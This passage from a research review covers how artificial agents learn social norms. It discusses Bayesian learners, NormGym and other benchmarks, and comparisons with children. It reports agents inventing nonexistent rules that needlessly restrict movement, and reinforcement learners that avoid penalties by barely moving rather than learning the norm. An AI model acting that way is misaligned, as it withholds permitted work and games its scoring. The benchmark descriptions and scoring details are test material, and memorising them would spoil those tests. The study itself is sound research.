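In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, who were certain of five norms. These included the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The learner, which had the egalitarian role, had to identify these five norms among 68 candidates. Each run lasted 300 steps, and Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times.

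The learner found most of the five norms, although some applied only occasionally. But it also accepted many norms that nobody was following. In the next table, recall is the share of the five norms it found, and precision is the share of its accepted norms that were real. The last two columns are calculated from averages, so they are approximate.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | Norms accepted | False norms among them |
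|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 7 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 12 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 13 | 9 |

A precision of 0.32 is much better than guessing, since only 7% of the candidate norms were real. But the learner accepts a norm only when it assigns it a probability of at least 95%, so if its probabilities were right, no more than about one in 20 accepted norms should be false. About two in three were false, and more observation made the problem worse, whereas a sound learner should gradually discard false norms.

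The number of false norms the learner accepted depended little on the number of real ones. It accepted about nine when the experienced agents followed one norm, and 11 or 12 when they followed two, three or four.

### Why most of the norms were false

Oldenburg and Tan inspected the runs and found two causes. First, the learner mistook facts about the environment for norms. For example, it often concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. No such norm existed, but the cleaner kept the river from ever getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

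An observation that is equally likely with and without a norm shouldn't change a Bayesian's belief, so the two sets of plans must have differed somewhere. Perhaps an agent that is forbidden to move in heavy dirt has an extra reason to keep the river clean, which would make ordinary cleaning look like evidence for the norm.

A care robot could make the same mistake. If all the residents are in the dining room at noon, nobody uses the corridor, and the robot may infer that the corridor is off limits at mealtimes. It would then stay out even if someone fell there.

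The second cause is that many candidates overlap. Twenty-one of the 68 are versions of the duty to clean the river, one for each combination of seven dirt levels and three roles. Whenever the river is more than 60% dirty, all seven versions for cleaners predict that the cleaner will clean it. A learner that considered the seven together would find that it needs only one of them to explain the cleaning. Statisticians call this explaining away, and a learner that updates each norm separately can't do it.

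Two of these norms show the effect. Norm A requires cleaners to clean when the river is more than 30% dirty, and norm B when it is more than 40% dirty. The learner first sees nine cleanings, all above 40%. Each is twice as likely if at least one norm is in force as if neither is. The learner then sees five more cleanings at 35%, where only norm A requires cleaning.

| | A, updated separately | B, updated separately | A, considered jointly | B, considered jointly |
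|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| After nine cleanings above 40% | 96% | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| After five more at 35% | 99.9% | 96% | 97% | 8% |

After the first nine cleanings, the joint learner assigns a 98% probability to at least one of the norms existing, but it can't determine which. The five later cleanings resolve this ambiguity, and the probability it assigns to B drops almost to its starting value. The separate learner accepts both norms after nine observations and never revises its estimate for B.

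Believing in B does no harm if A is the real norm, because a cleaner who obeys A also obeys B. Some of the nine false norms may have been redundant in this way. But if B were the real norm, a false belief in A would create unnecessary work, and a false ban on moving could leave the robot standing still. The count of false norms doesn't distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones.

Language models also acquire false norms. Each test in NormGym has one hidden norm, but Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules. GPT-5.6 Sol produced fewer, but only 34% of them were even partly correct. The most common false rules concerned zones or regions, which made up 41% of Claude Opus 5's errors. These agents reason in words and do not update each norm separately, so replacing that update would not be enough to prevent false norms in every kind of learner.

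The Bayesian learner also made the opposite mistake of missing a real norm. After 300 steps, its average belief in the farmer's duty to pay was only 0.4. The farmer had to catch the cleaner to pay it, and often failed. The learner couldn't tell an agent that tries and fails from one that has no duty, so it often concluded that there was no such norm. Its belief may also have varied widely between runs. If it ended up nearly certain one way or the other each time, it accepted the duty in about five of 13 runs. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a better learner should recognize unintentional failures, as people do when a friend runs for a bus to be on time and misses it.

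Agents with all five real norms collected more apples in total than agents with none, and far fewer of their fields dried out. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. The limits on picking apples had little effect, perhaps because the agents could have immediately eaten the apples that these limits saved for later.

### Norms that survive and norms that disappear

A community's members change, so its norms last only if newcomers learn them. To study this, Oldenburg and Tan gave six agents limited lifespans, with two agents in each role. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer took over its role, starting with a belief of 0.05 in every norm.

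The prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it by watching all five other agents. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as the learner in the first test needed to learn most of them, and in many cases the whole group forgot them.

One reason is that each obligation applied to a single role, so a new cleaner could learn its duties only from the other cleaner. Another is that every ten steps, each agent in this test randomly redrew the set of norms it followed, including each norm with a probability equal to its belief in it. An agent that is 80% sure of a duty that takes 30 steps will keep it through three draws only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Otherwise it gives up partway, and observers see it fail to do its duty. A prohibition has no task to interrupt, and an agent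 that drops one for ten steps will break it only if an opportunity arises.

In this situation, the learner also wrongly assumes that the others already know the norms for certain. It therefore treats an uncertain newcomer's hesitation as evidence against a norm, so a few doubtful agents can make the others doubtful too.

People can prevent some of this loss by talking, whereas the agents in the orchard had no way to ask each other what the norms were. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, taught procedures for sharing a parking lot to 1,348 people in pairs. Partners who chose the same space paid a high price, while partners who chose different spaces of the same color got a discount. In one procedure, the partners took the two cheapest spaces of one color and took turns having the cheaper one. When partners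 had learned different procedures and could not discuss them, they often settled on a simpler one or lost the procedure altogether. The simpler versions dropped the turn-taking, so one person always got the better deal. A single chance to talk halfway through did much to preserve the original procedures.

### Norms that nobody started with

Oldenburg and Tan also ran the simulation with three learners and no experienced agents. All three assumed there might be shared norms, and each tried out norms at random. With 68 candidate norms, each at a 5% probability, a new agent follows three or four arbitrary norms at a time. The others take its behavior as evidence and start to follow the same norms, which provides more evidence. Within 300 steps, the agents had agreed on several norms without any punishment or reward for following them.

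Many of these norms were useless. In about eight of 13 runs, the agents came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. In about six, they agreed that nobody may move while facing east. One of the most common norms, that egalitarians should clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, was useful. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that useless norms last because the agents incur a penalty for breaking any norm they believe in, whatever its effects. They expect better norms from agents that consider whether a norm is worth following.

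This matters wherever several robots of the same kind work together. If one care robot wrongly avoids the corridor at noon, a second could take this as evidence of a norm, and the first could then become more confident by watching the second. To prevent this, a robot that learns from others would need to distinguish people from robots.

### Hundreds of steps or millions

Oldenburg and Tan report that their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than model-free reinforcement learning. A model-free learner improves by trial and error, without predicting the consequences of its actions or representing norms as rules. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes 24 such agents in an orchard with berries of five colors. Berries ripened faster when more of them were the same color, but different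 groups of agents preferred different colors. Some groups eventually stopped planting their favorite color and supported another group's. The standard runs lasted 10 million steps, about 33,000 times as long as the 300 steps in Oldenburg and Tan's apple orchard.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave similar agents a network that learned to predict which behavior the group punishes, and a reward for punishing in line with those predictions. The researchers stopped training the network after 50 million steps because results got worse if training continued. One possible reason is that once punishment has stopped a behavior, the network gets no new examples of it and loses its ability to predict that the group would punish it.

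The difference in steps reflects what the learners started with more than how efficiently they reason. The model-free agents had to discover how to move, eat and plant, and they had no established convention to copy. The Bayesian learner started with a working model of the orchard, the value of an apple to everyone in it, a list of norms that included the right ones, and three agents already following them. The difference would probably be much smaller if a model-free learner had the same help, but nobody has run that comparison.

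An agent that has learned a rule can plan how to follow it in a place it has never seen, and can stop following it as soon as the rule changes. A model-free agent has to relearn its habits through practice in either case, but once it has them, it can act without planning each time. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that an agent could learn a norm as a rule and then practice until complying becomes a habit.

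In some of Vinitsky and colleagues' runs, the model-free agents also settled on a convention of planting mostly blue berries, although every agent preferred red or green.

### Where the candidate norms come from

Learning this quickly has three main requirements. The learner must see everything every agent does, but a robot in a library sees only part of one room. It must predict each agent's behavior under each candidate norm, which for 68 norms and three agents means 204 sets of predictions at every step. Somebody must also write the language for expressing rules and choose the candidate norms. Other researchers have worked mainly on the last two requirements.

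Bayesian norm learning began with lists of candidates too. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, which Oren and Meneguzzi first presented in 2013, looked for states that other agents always reach or always avoid. The simplest version works only if every agent obeys the norms. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues allowed for violations by comparing the odds of each norm with the odds that there is no norm. Their agents traveled between points on a map, and the learner knew each agent's destination and possible routes.

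Suppose four routes lead to a destination, and a candidate norm rules out three of them. A traveler who obeys the norm must take the fourth, while a traveler with no norm takes it a quarter of the time. Seeing someone take it favors the norm by about 4 to 1. If the learner assumes that people ignore norms 1% of the time, seeing someone take a forbidden route counts against the norm by 100 to 1. This learner reacts to a violation far more strongly than the learner in the orchard does, which is justified only if violations really are that rare.

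After watching 20 journeys, Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian learner would have complied with the real norms in 65% of its journeys, and it considered 96% of the permitted journeys acceptable. Two earlier methods did much worse. Oren and Meneguzzi's method inferred so many norms that it ruled out every permitted journey. The Bayesian learner always adopted the 18 most likely norms, but only seven were in force, so at least 11 were false or redundant. Redundant norms do not lower the learner's scores, which measure behavior, but they do lower precision in Oldenburg and Tan's test.

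*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaced the earlier list of 1,932 norms with a grammar that can generate infinitely many. The program starts with a random norm, replaces part of it at random, and tends to keep the change if the result explains the observations better. Simpler norms start with a higher probability. The grammar can also join a permission to another norm, and the program evaluates the two together, so it can reject a part that adds nothing.

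They tested this on a simulated robot arm that sorted blocks. The hidden norm was that after a red block goes into zone 1, the next block must go into zone 2, except that square blocks may go into zone 3. The program's most probable norm was the right one, or an equivalent, as long as the robot ignored the norm no more than a quarter of the time. With more violations, the program's best explanation was sometimes that there was no norm. They tried only one hidden norm in this task. Separate searches also did not settle on the same range of answers, so the program's probabilities are less reliable than its best guess.

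Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to directly prevent agents from learning false norms. Their simulated medical agents practice a suspected norm, check it against the environment, and change their beliefs more smoothly than Bayes' rule would. The agents learned two clinical protocols without forming a strong belief in any of 30 invalid norms. This check requires an environment that shows whether a norm is valid. Patient outcomes can show this in a clinic, but a library has no comparable measure.

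Since 2025, researchers have used language models to propose candidate rules, mostly for tasks other than learning norms. In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent learns the rules of a video game while keeping 20 candidate theories. If someone tells it "yellow kills you", a language model suggests rules that fit, and Bayesian inference weighs them against what happens in the game. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), a language model proposes 35 rules in English that a single picture might illustrate. The agent keeps the more probable ones, then chooses the new picture it should learn most from.

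Language models can also reduce the computation needed for planning. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the model writes short programs that might describe how another agent behaves. Each program directly gives the agent's next action, so the learner can test it against observations without working out a plan. Yu and Thompson used a similar method on their parking experiment. A language model wrote five programs for each pair's strategy, based on the pair's conversation and early choices. The best programs' average match with people's later choices was 66%, compared with 4.5% for random choice. Programs written by trained people for some of the pairs scored 56%.

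*Reading the Room* (2026) instructs a language model to state a norm, look for counterexamples in how others respond, and revise the norm, all without explicit probabilities. This is simpler than the Bayesian methods but loses their main advantage, which is that anyone can check how much each observation changed the result.

A language model's suggestions come from its training text, so it will readily propose "no talking at the tables" but may never propose that visitors must walk around the reading room clockwise. The learner's hypothesis space would then lack such a rule.

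## Language-model agents in communities with unfamiliar rules

Li and colleagues built NormGym, a test of how well language models can learn arbitrary norms from what happens around them. One of its 50 norms is that everyone must walk clockwise around the edge of the room.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behavior caused them, and act differently afterward. A robot in a library can fail at any of these steps. It may miss the librarian's frown, mistake it for a complaint about volume when the library forbids all talking, or understand the complaint and still talk on its next visit.

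The essay calls an agent competent if it predicts sanctions well enough to avoid them, and compliant if it follows the community's rules even when nobody would punish a violation. A competent agent could therefore still break rules whenever it expects to go unpunished. NormGym can't detect this because it penalizes every violation.

The essay measures competence by comparing an agent that has to learn a community's norms with one that already knows them. The less reward the learner loses relative to the other agent, averaged over many possible communities, the more competent it is. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, even a perfect learner has to break it once, so its loss can't be zero. But if other people break the rule in public, a newcomer can learn from their mistakes without losing any reward.

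### One episode from start to finish

NormGym is a grid seen from above, laid out as a café, a library or one of eight other public places. Six to ten agents, in orange, green or blue shirts, run errands there. The model under test controls one of them, the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the others. Each community has one norm from one of four families.

| Family | Number of norms | What the norms restrict | Example |
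|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | where an agent may go | Nobody may leave through the bottom door. |
| Procedure | 11 | how or when an agent may act | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns. |
| Coordination | 16 | how agents line up | The queue goes one step left, then straight back from the counter. |
| Allocation | 11 | who gets a shared resource | Agents fill the seats from left to right. |

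An agent can always break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on it for one step. The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal it reaches. It loses 20 for a violation, 5 for causing a collision and 0.1 for each step.

The following episode is made up, but it follows the procedure Li and colleagues used. The hidden norm is that nobody may leave through the bottom door.

1. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café, everyone's position and its current goal. The prompt asks it to infer the group's norm. The model replies with its reasoning, a move, its current belief about the norm in plain English, and its confidence in that belief. At first it has no belief.
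2. At step 12, an agent in orange leaves through the bottom door and gets a red cross. (Every community includes one agent that ignores the norm, so that the newcomer has violations to observe.) The cross fits several norms on the list. Perhaps nobody may use the bottom door, or everyone must use the left one, or everyone must use the right one, or each color has its own door: left for orange, bottom for green and right for blue.
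3. At step 20, an agent in green leaves through the right door and gets no cross. This leaves two of these norms: a ban on the bottom door, and a rule that everyone must use the right one. At step 31, an agent in blue leaves through the left door, also without a cross, so the model should now believe that only the bottom door is off limits.
4. After 200 steps, the experimenters save the model's latest belief. The model can't revise it from then on.
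5. In the tests, the model gets new starting points and goals. It might have to take a seat at the bottom right and then leave. The bottom door is now the nearest exit, so an agent that ignores the norm will break it. The model passes only if it reaches both goals without a single violation.

The model takes three tests in the café and three in a place it has never seen, wearing each color once in each place. In this example, it took two compliant exits to identify the norm, because the sanction alone was consistent with several norms.

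### How often the models succeeded

The table shows the share of tests each model passed and the share of goals it reached in the café whether or not it broke the norm.

| Model | Passed, café | Passed, new place | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

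Four smaller open models passed between 0% and 4% of the tests. The three large models reached most of their goals, so moving around the café was not the main difficulty. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come close to the comparison the essay proposes. Its pass rate was 46.7 percentage points lower when it did not have the norm in advance, and it still failed 9.3% of the tests when it did.

The models mostly carried over what they learned in the café to the new places, which no one has shown for the camera-based systems. But the ranking of the top two models is uncertain. Each model went through the learning phase only once per norm, and all the tests that followed depended on the same belief. The café scores therefore rest on about 50 independent results, with a standard error of up to seven points, so Claude Opus 5's 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance. In the café, Claude Opus 5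 passed more of the tests on queues (66.7% against 20.8%), but GPT-5.6 Sol passed more of those on allocation (48.5% against 30.3%).

Li and colleagues also report 88% for humans, but this figure counts only the best result for each norm and is not an average. Fifty people each attempted two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each norm. The researchers wanted to confirm that people can solve the tasks. If everyone had a 41% chance of learning any given norm, at least one of four people would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). The average participant may therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5, or considerably better.

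### Learning from one's own penalties

One run shows most clearly that models learn mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from compliant behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule against moving within six cells of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves, about three per step, without penalty. The model dropped this rule only at step 96, after receiving a penalty itself.

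NormGym penalizes every violation immediately, so the first of those 173 unpunished moves was enough to disprove the rule. Even a learner that thought the community overlooks nine violations out of ten should have abandoned the rule. Each unpunished move would then count against it by only 1 to 0.9, but all 173 together count against it by about 80 million to 1.

The average results are weaker evidence of failure than this case is. Most compliant moves reveal nothing new, because walking across an empty floor is consistent with nearly every norm on the list. Even an ideal learner would therefore change its beliefs much less after a typical compliant move than after a typical violation.

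The prompts also contained more information about the model's own violations than about other agents'. They described the model's own penalties in words and kept a record of up to five earlier ones after these had dropped out of its ten-step memory. Another agent's penalty appeared only as a red cross in the picture for a single step. The written record of past steps listed where the other agents had been, but not whether they had received a penalty. The model might learn more from other agents if the record included their penalties, and this would be simple to test.

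Most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on others' behavior and their own violations. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a 2026 paper, argues that an important function of a sanction is to inform everyone who sees it or hears about it. The paper gives the example of someone who complains to a friend about the prime minister. The prime minister never hears the complaint, but the friend learns what people expect of a prime minister. A care robot that learned only from its own penalties would have to break each rule in the building, and offend someone, before learning it.

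The models' beliefs became more accurate over about the first 50 steps and then largely leveled off, although the models continued to break the norm and receive penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each belief, including its own, from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these ratings, but they saw each rating and the reasons for it before they answered, which may have made them more likely to agree.

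A model could find the real norm and still add false ones. In one run, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several off-limits areas. Of the rules in its final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the true norm, and another 29% only repeated the instructions.

The scoring does little to discourage models from following rules that don't exist. Suppose the nearest door might be forbidden and the next one is ten steps farther. A model loses 1 point for the detour and 20 for a violation, so the detour is worthwhile if the chance that the nearest door is forbidden is above 5%. A model that avoids doors and corners for no reason can still pass every test, as long as it reaches its goals in time.

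### Group chats

Models seem to learn more from others' behavior when the norms concern how people talk. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed six models in simulated group chats, each with a hidden norm. In one chat, students responded to bad exam results with dark jokes, so a sympathetic message was out of place. The other members, played by a language model, followed the norm and reacted when the tested model broke it. Each tested model took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

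Claude Opus 4.7 made a repair, meaning it backed down, apologized or changed its tone, after 84.3% of sanctions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so after 79.7%. The four open models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Across all six models, direct criticism led to a repair 80.4% of the time, but mocking imitation did so only 61.4% of the time. A repair shows that the model noticed the disapproval, but not that it identified the norm, because an apology alone counts as a repair.

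Jacniacki and Bilski also counted how often the others had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more demonstrations went with a smaller share of later actions that broke the norm (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). For the open models, the correlation was close to zero. This suggests that the stronger models learn from compliant behavior, but the correlation could also arise without learning. If a norm suits a model's usual style, the model will break it later and less often, so more demonstrations will come before the first violation even if the model learns nothing from them.

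The norms in these chats were also familiar. A model can already joke, sympathize or write formally, so it only has to infer which of these the group prefers. Even so, the models' existing habits interfered. Across the six models, compliance was 99% when the group preferred informal address, but only 64% when it preferred formal address.

### Training for the skill

Li and colleagues tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms. They used 33 norms for training and kept 17 for testing, with a separate training run for each family. They trained one version to pick the hidden norm from a list, another to choose permitted moves, a third to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm, and a fourth to do both the choosing and the judging of moves.

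All four versions improved at what they had practiced. The judging version, for instance, rose from 53.4% to 79.9% correct, where guessing would give 50%. But the improvement hardly carried over to the full test. In the café, the untrained model passed none of the 51 tests (three for each of 17 norms), and the best version, which practiced moving and judging, passed seven (13.7%). Those seven passes could come from as few as three norms. The trained models' beliefs still hardly changed after other agents' violations. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

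The researchers also trained reinforcement learners, which start with no knowledge of language or cafés. Each learner had a million steps to learn a single norm, 5,000 times as many as the language models. The learners used two kinds of network and passed 8.0% and 12.7% of the tests in the café, and 2.0% in new places. They passed no tests on procedure or coordination norms.

Most of the learners had come to avoid penalties by doing very little. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they reached at least 98% of their goals in the café. With the penalties, they reached 10.7% and 16.0%, and in about a fifth of the tests they never moved. A learner that stands still avoids most violations without learning which routes are allowed. The penalties raised the pass rate by only one to four percentage points.

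### Following a rule that someone states

The models do much better when someone tells them the rule, even if it contradicts what they would otherwise predict. In *LUDIUS*, a vision-language model controls a simulated household robot through a week of family life. One of its six parts follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot receives a description of the household's customs in advance. The strongest models passed 85 to 87 of the 100 episodes in this part.

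A model could do well here by following the instructions or by relying on what it already knows about Seollal. To find out which, the researchers reversed the customs in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for instance. They tested seven models on each episode, for a total of 77 pairings. The model passed under the original customs in 57 pairings, and in 56 of those it also passed under the reversed ones. A model that relied on its training would have kept serving the elders first. The comparison excludes the 20 pairings in which the model failed under the original customs, and all the episodes concern one family.

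These results suggest that the low scores in NormGym do not come from an unwillingness to follow strange rules. A robot that can ask "Who should I serve first?" may not need to infer the rule at all, if it knows there is a rule to ask about.

That is often where models fail with familiar norms. *NormAct*, the test of unspoken norms mentioned earlier, covers 550 simulated scenes. In each, the robot can do an everyday job properly or improperly, such as crossing a road at the crosswalk or walking straight across. With no hint that a norm applied, three models reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A general hint, such as a reminder about traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%.

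The models presumably already knew that pedestrians should use crosswalks. In a further test with one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, compliance was 21.6% without help and only 24.5% when the model was given five general norms from a large database. Describing the relevant objects in the scene, without mentioning a norm, raised compliance to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% reached when the model was told the rule. However, people wrote those descriptions and chose what to include, so the model had less to notice on its own.

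Both tests report how often a model reached its goal without breaking the norm, so their results can stand side by side.

| Test | Kind of norm | Models | Norm not stated | Norm stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormGym | arbitrary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 90.7% |
| *NormAct* | familiar | average of three older models | 20.3% | 50.6% |

Models did worse with norms they already knew. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the instructions probably matter too. In NormGym, the prompt states that the model's goal is to infer the group's norm, and the model has 200 steps to do it. In the other test, nothing prompts the model to think about norms. A robot in a real library wouldn't be prompted to either, and most of what it saw would have nothing to do with norms.

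As the hints became more explicit, agents failed less often by overlooking the norm, but more often by sacrificing either the norm or the goal for the other. This second kind of failure rose from 6.8% of attempts with no hint to 21.9% with the rule stated.

### Copying habits along with norms

A newcomer also has to separate what the community requires from what its members happen to do. *Reading the Room* tested this in a group of language models that discuss difficult exam questions. The newcomer, a small model, benefits from seeing the others' reasoning, but they share it only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm. The norm might be to include a certain symbol or to replace "and" with the invented word "drendal". If the message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." This sanction is less informative than a red cross because the newcomer can't tell which part of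 its message was wrong.

Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norms, even when a large model wrote their messages. The researchers then added a step in which another model edits each message to fit the community's norm. The simplest version, which imitates the established members' messages, followed the norm 61% of the time on average, more than any version that first worked out a rule in words.

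The researchers exposed a weakness of imitation by giving individual members habits that nobody enforced. The editing models copied these habits too, and the better they followed the norm, the more habits they copied. Writing down a rule did not prevent this. In one case, the norm required a single symbol, but the inferred rule also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". All the established members follow the norm, so the models could have ruled out anything that only one of them did.

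The researchers next limited messages to 200 words and gave members habits that used up much of that space, such as opening with a sonnet. The models kept the habits. With the strongest editing model, the newcomer's accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half, because the copied material left too little room for the answer.

Li and colleagues found less copying in NormGym. They chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test, then gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, however, it interpreted the pauses as signs of rules about queuing and right of way. This is probably close to the model's best performance, because the researchers chose norms it had already learned perfectly. The editing models in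 the other study were also mostly smaller.

### Giving a model explicit beliefs

An agent in NormGym states one belief at a time and decides when to change it. A designer could instead require the agent to keep several candidate norms and update the probability of each, as the Bayesian rule learners do.

One method in *Reading the Room* revises a norm in words, without probabilities. It worked especially well for norms about symbols, but plain imitation did better overall.

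*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that current models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, they come close to the exact probabilities and stay consistent over ten pieces of evidence, at least in problems that have an exact formula. If they can also run code, they can handle problems without such a formula. The difficulty in NormGym may therefore lie in recognizing that an uneventful move is evidence, rather than in calculating the probabilities.

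Two other recent methods would make that harder to overlook. *LAMB* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several hypotheses at once and scores each by how well it predicted what just happened:

evidence for a hypothesis = log P(outcome | hypothesis) − the average of this quantity over all hypotheses

Suppose an agent moves close to someone from another group and receives no penalty. This outcome had a probability of 5% under a hypothesis that forbids such moves and 90% under each of two others. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −3.00, −0.11 and −0.11, with an average of −1.07. Subtracting the average from each logarithm gives the first hypothesis a score of −1.93 and the others 0.96 each. A learner using this method would get evidence against the false rule from each of the 173 moves, without having to break the rule itself.

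*Memento 3* (2026) has a language model write candidate rules in a rulebook and then turn them into a program that simulates the environment. The agent checks the program's predictions against its record of past events and revises the rules when they don't match. In NormGym, such a program would have predicted 173 penalties that never came. Neither method was designed for norms, and both depend on the language model to propose the right rule. They would also need a record of other agents' penalties, which the NormGym prompts don't include.

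Newer models may also do better without such additions. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, which all appear in the household test. In that test, GPT-6 Astra passed 85% of the episodes about stated customs, compared with 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody appears to have published NormGym scores for these newer models, so it is unclear whether they are also better at inferring unstated rules.

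## How the systems compare with children

A three-year-old can learn a norm from one action and the Companion learner from one sentence, but whether they are equally quick depends on what each started with. The first table shows what the main systems started with.

| Learner | Evidence | Examples | Given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old children | a deliberate action, without explanation | 1 | three years among people, language, a grasp of others' goals |
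| Sarathy and colleagues' belief intervals | yes-or-no answers from many people | about 30 per norm | the actions, the operator, the name of the context |
| Ayub and Wagner's Pepper | yes-or-no answers from one person | 1 or 2 per norm | six actions, a network that recognizes places |
| Karpinski and colleagues' two-branch network | average ratings of scenes | 120 scenes per room | nine actions, networks already trained on photographs |
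| Olson and Forbus's Companion learner | English sentences | 1 per norm | a parser, a knowledge base, rules for spotting norms |
| Tan and colleagues' ownership learner | corrections, and actions that drew none | about 6 corrections per task | the form of a norm, a way to describe objects |
| Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learner | other agents' behavior | 300 steps, three agents | 68 candidate norms, a model of the orchard and everyone's goals |
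| Language models tested by Li and colleagues | behavior and sanctions | 200 steps | training on human text, a prompt to look for a norm |

The numbers in the third column can't be used to rank the learners, because their units differ. A sentence given to the Companion learner states the whole norm, while a step in the orchard may be just an agent walking across the grass.

The second table shows what the same learners do with their evidence.

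| Learner | How it handles context | What generalizes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old children | object only where the act is a mistake | the norm, to other people | norms that don't exist |
| Belief intervals | a label from the experimenters | nothing | counting one room's answers toward another |
| Pepper | the type of room, from camera images | answers, to rooms of the same type | certainty after one answer |
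| Two-branch network | the room and the figures in it | ratings, to new scenes in the same rooms | losing one person's objection in the average |
| Companion learner | the place named in the sentence | nothing | near certainty from a narrow majority |
| Ownership learner | the object's owner, color and area | the norm, to similar objects | blaming the wrong norm or the wrong owner |
| Bayesian learner | conditions in the norm, including roles | the norm, to any situation it covers | false norms, about two in three of those it accepts |
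| Language models | a description in words | the norm, to new places | extra rules, and little learned from compliance |

Learners that go well beyond their examples also tend to invent norms that nobody holds. Children, the Bayesian learner and the language models all do both. The belief-interval learner avoids this error because it never goes beyond the questions that people have answered.

Older children generalize norms and are good at judging where a norm stops applying. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children in middle childhood briefly observed how people treated each other in an unfamiliar setting. They inferred what was usual there, extended it to kinds of behavior they hadn't seen, and acted on it in a social dilemma, but only in that setting. None of the systems in the tables has done all of this in one test.

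### A test that both could take

Nobody appears to have given children and any of these systems the same norm-learning task. The people who tried NormGym were adults, and they passed only 67% of the tests on who gets a shared resource, even counting just the best attempt at each norm. The tasks may therefore be too hard for small children. Partington and colleagues compared children with a Bayesian formula on the same evidence, but applying a formula doesn't involve interpreting a video or deciding what counts as an example.

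*Reading the Room* comes closest to a comparison. Its language models went on copying other members' pointless habits even when this used up their word limit. The paper contrasts this with a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied unnecessary steps less when doing so meant losing materials. The contrast is suggestive, but the tasks were very different. The models also had only two established members to learn from, so one member's habit could turn up in half the messages they saw. A child who saw a habit that often might well copy it too.

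The suction-cup experiment would be a reasonable basis for a shared test. Researchers would need new objects and actions, because a language model may have read about the original ones. Children and models would watch the same film of an adult who either acts confidently or seems to improvise, and then see a puppet do something else. The instructions should not mention rules. NormGym's prompt asks the model to infer a norm, whereas the children had to do this without being asked.

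The measure is harder to match because children protest without being asked, while most language models respond only when prompted, and a question such as "Was that wrong?" reveals what the experimenter is looking for. The machine would have to be able to interrupt. The test should also include scenes with no norm, so that constant objecting doesn't earn a high score, and later evidence that a norm the machine inferred is false. Comparing both children and machines with an ideal learner that has the same evidence would be more informative than comparing them with chance. *Is children's norm learning rational?* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2021) makes this argument for studies of children.

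### Why a short list of candidates needs few examples

Part of the difference between learners follows from arithmetic. Suppose a learner has H candidate rules, one of which is right. It sees randomly chosen situations, each correctly labeled "allowed" or "not allowed", and discards every rule that gets a label wrong. Then it picks any remaining rule.

A rule that is wrong in more than a share e of situations survives one example with a probability below 1 − e, and survives m examples with a probability below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−e × m). There are at most H such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below H × exp(−e × m). To keep this chance at or below d, the learner needs

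m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/d)) / e

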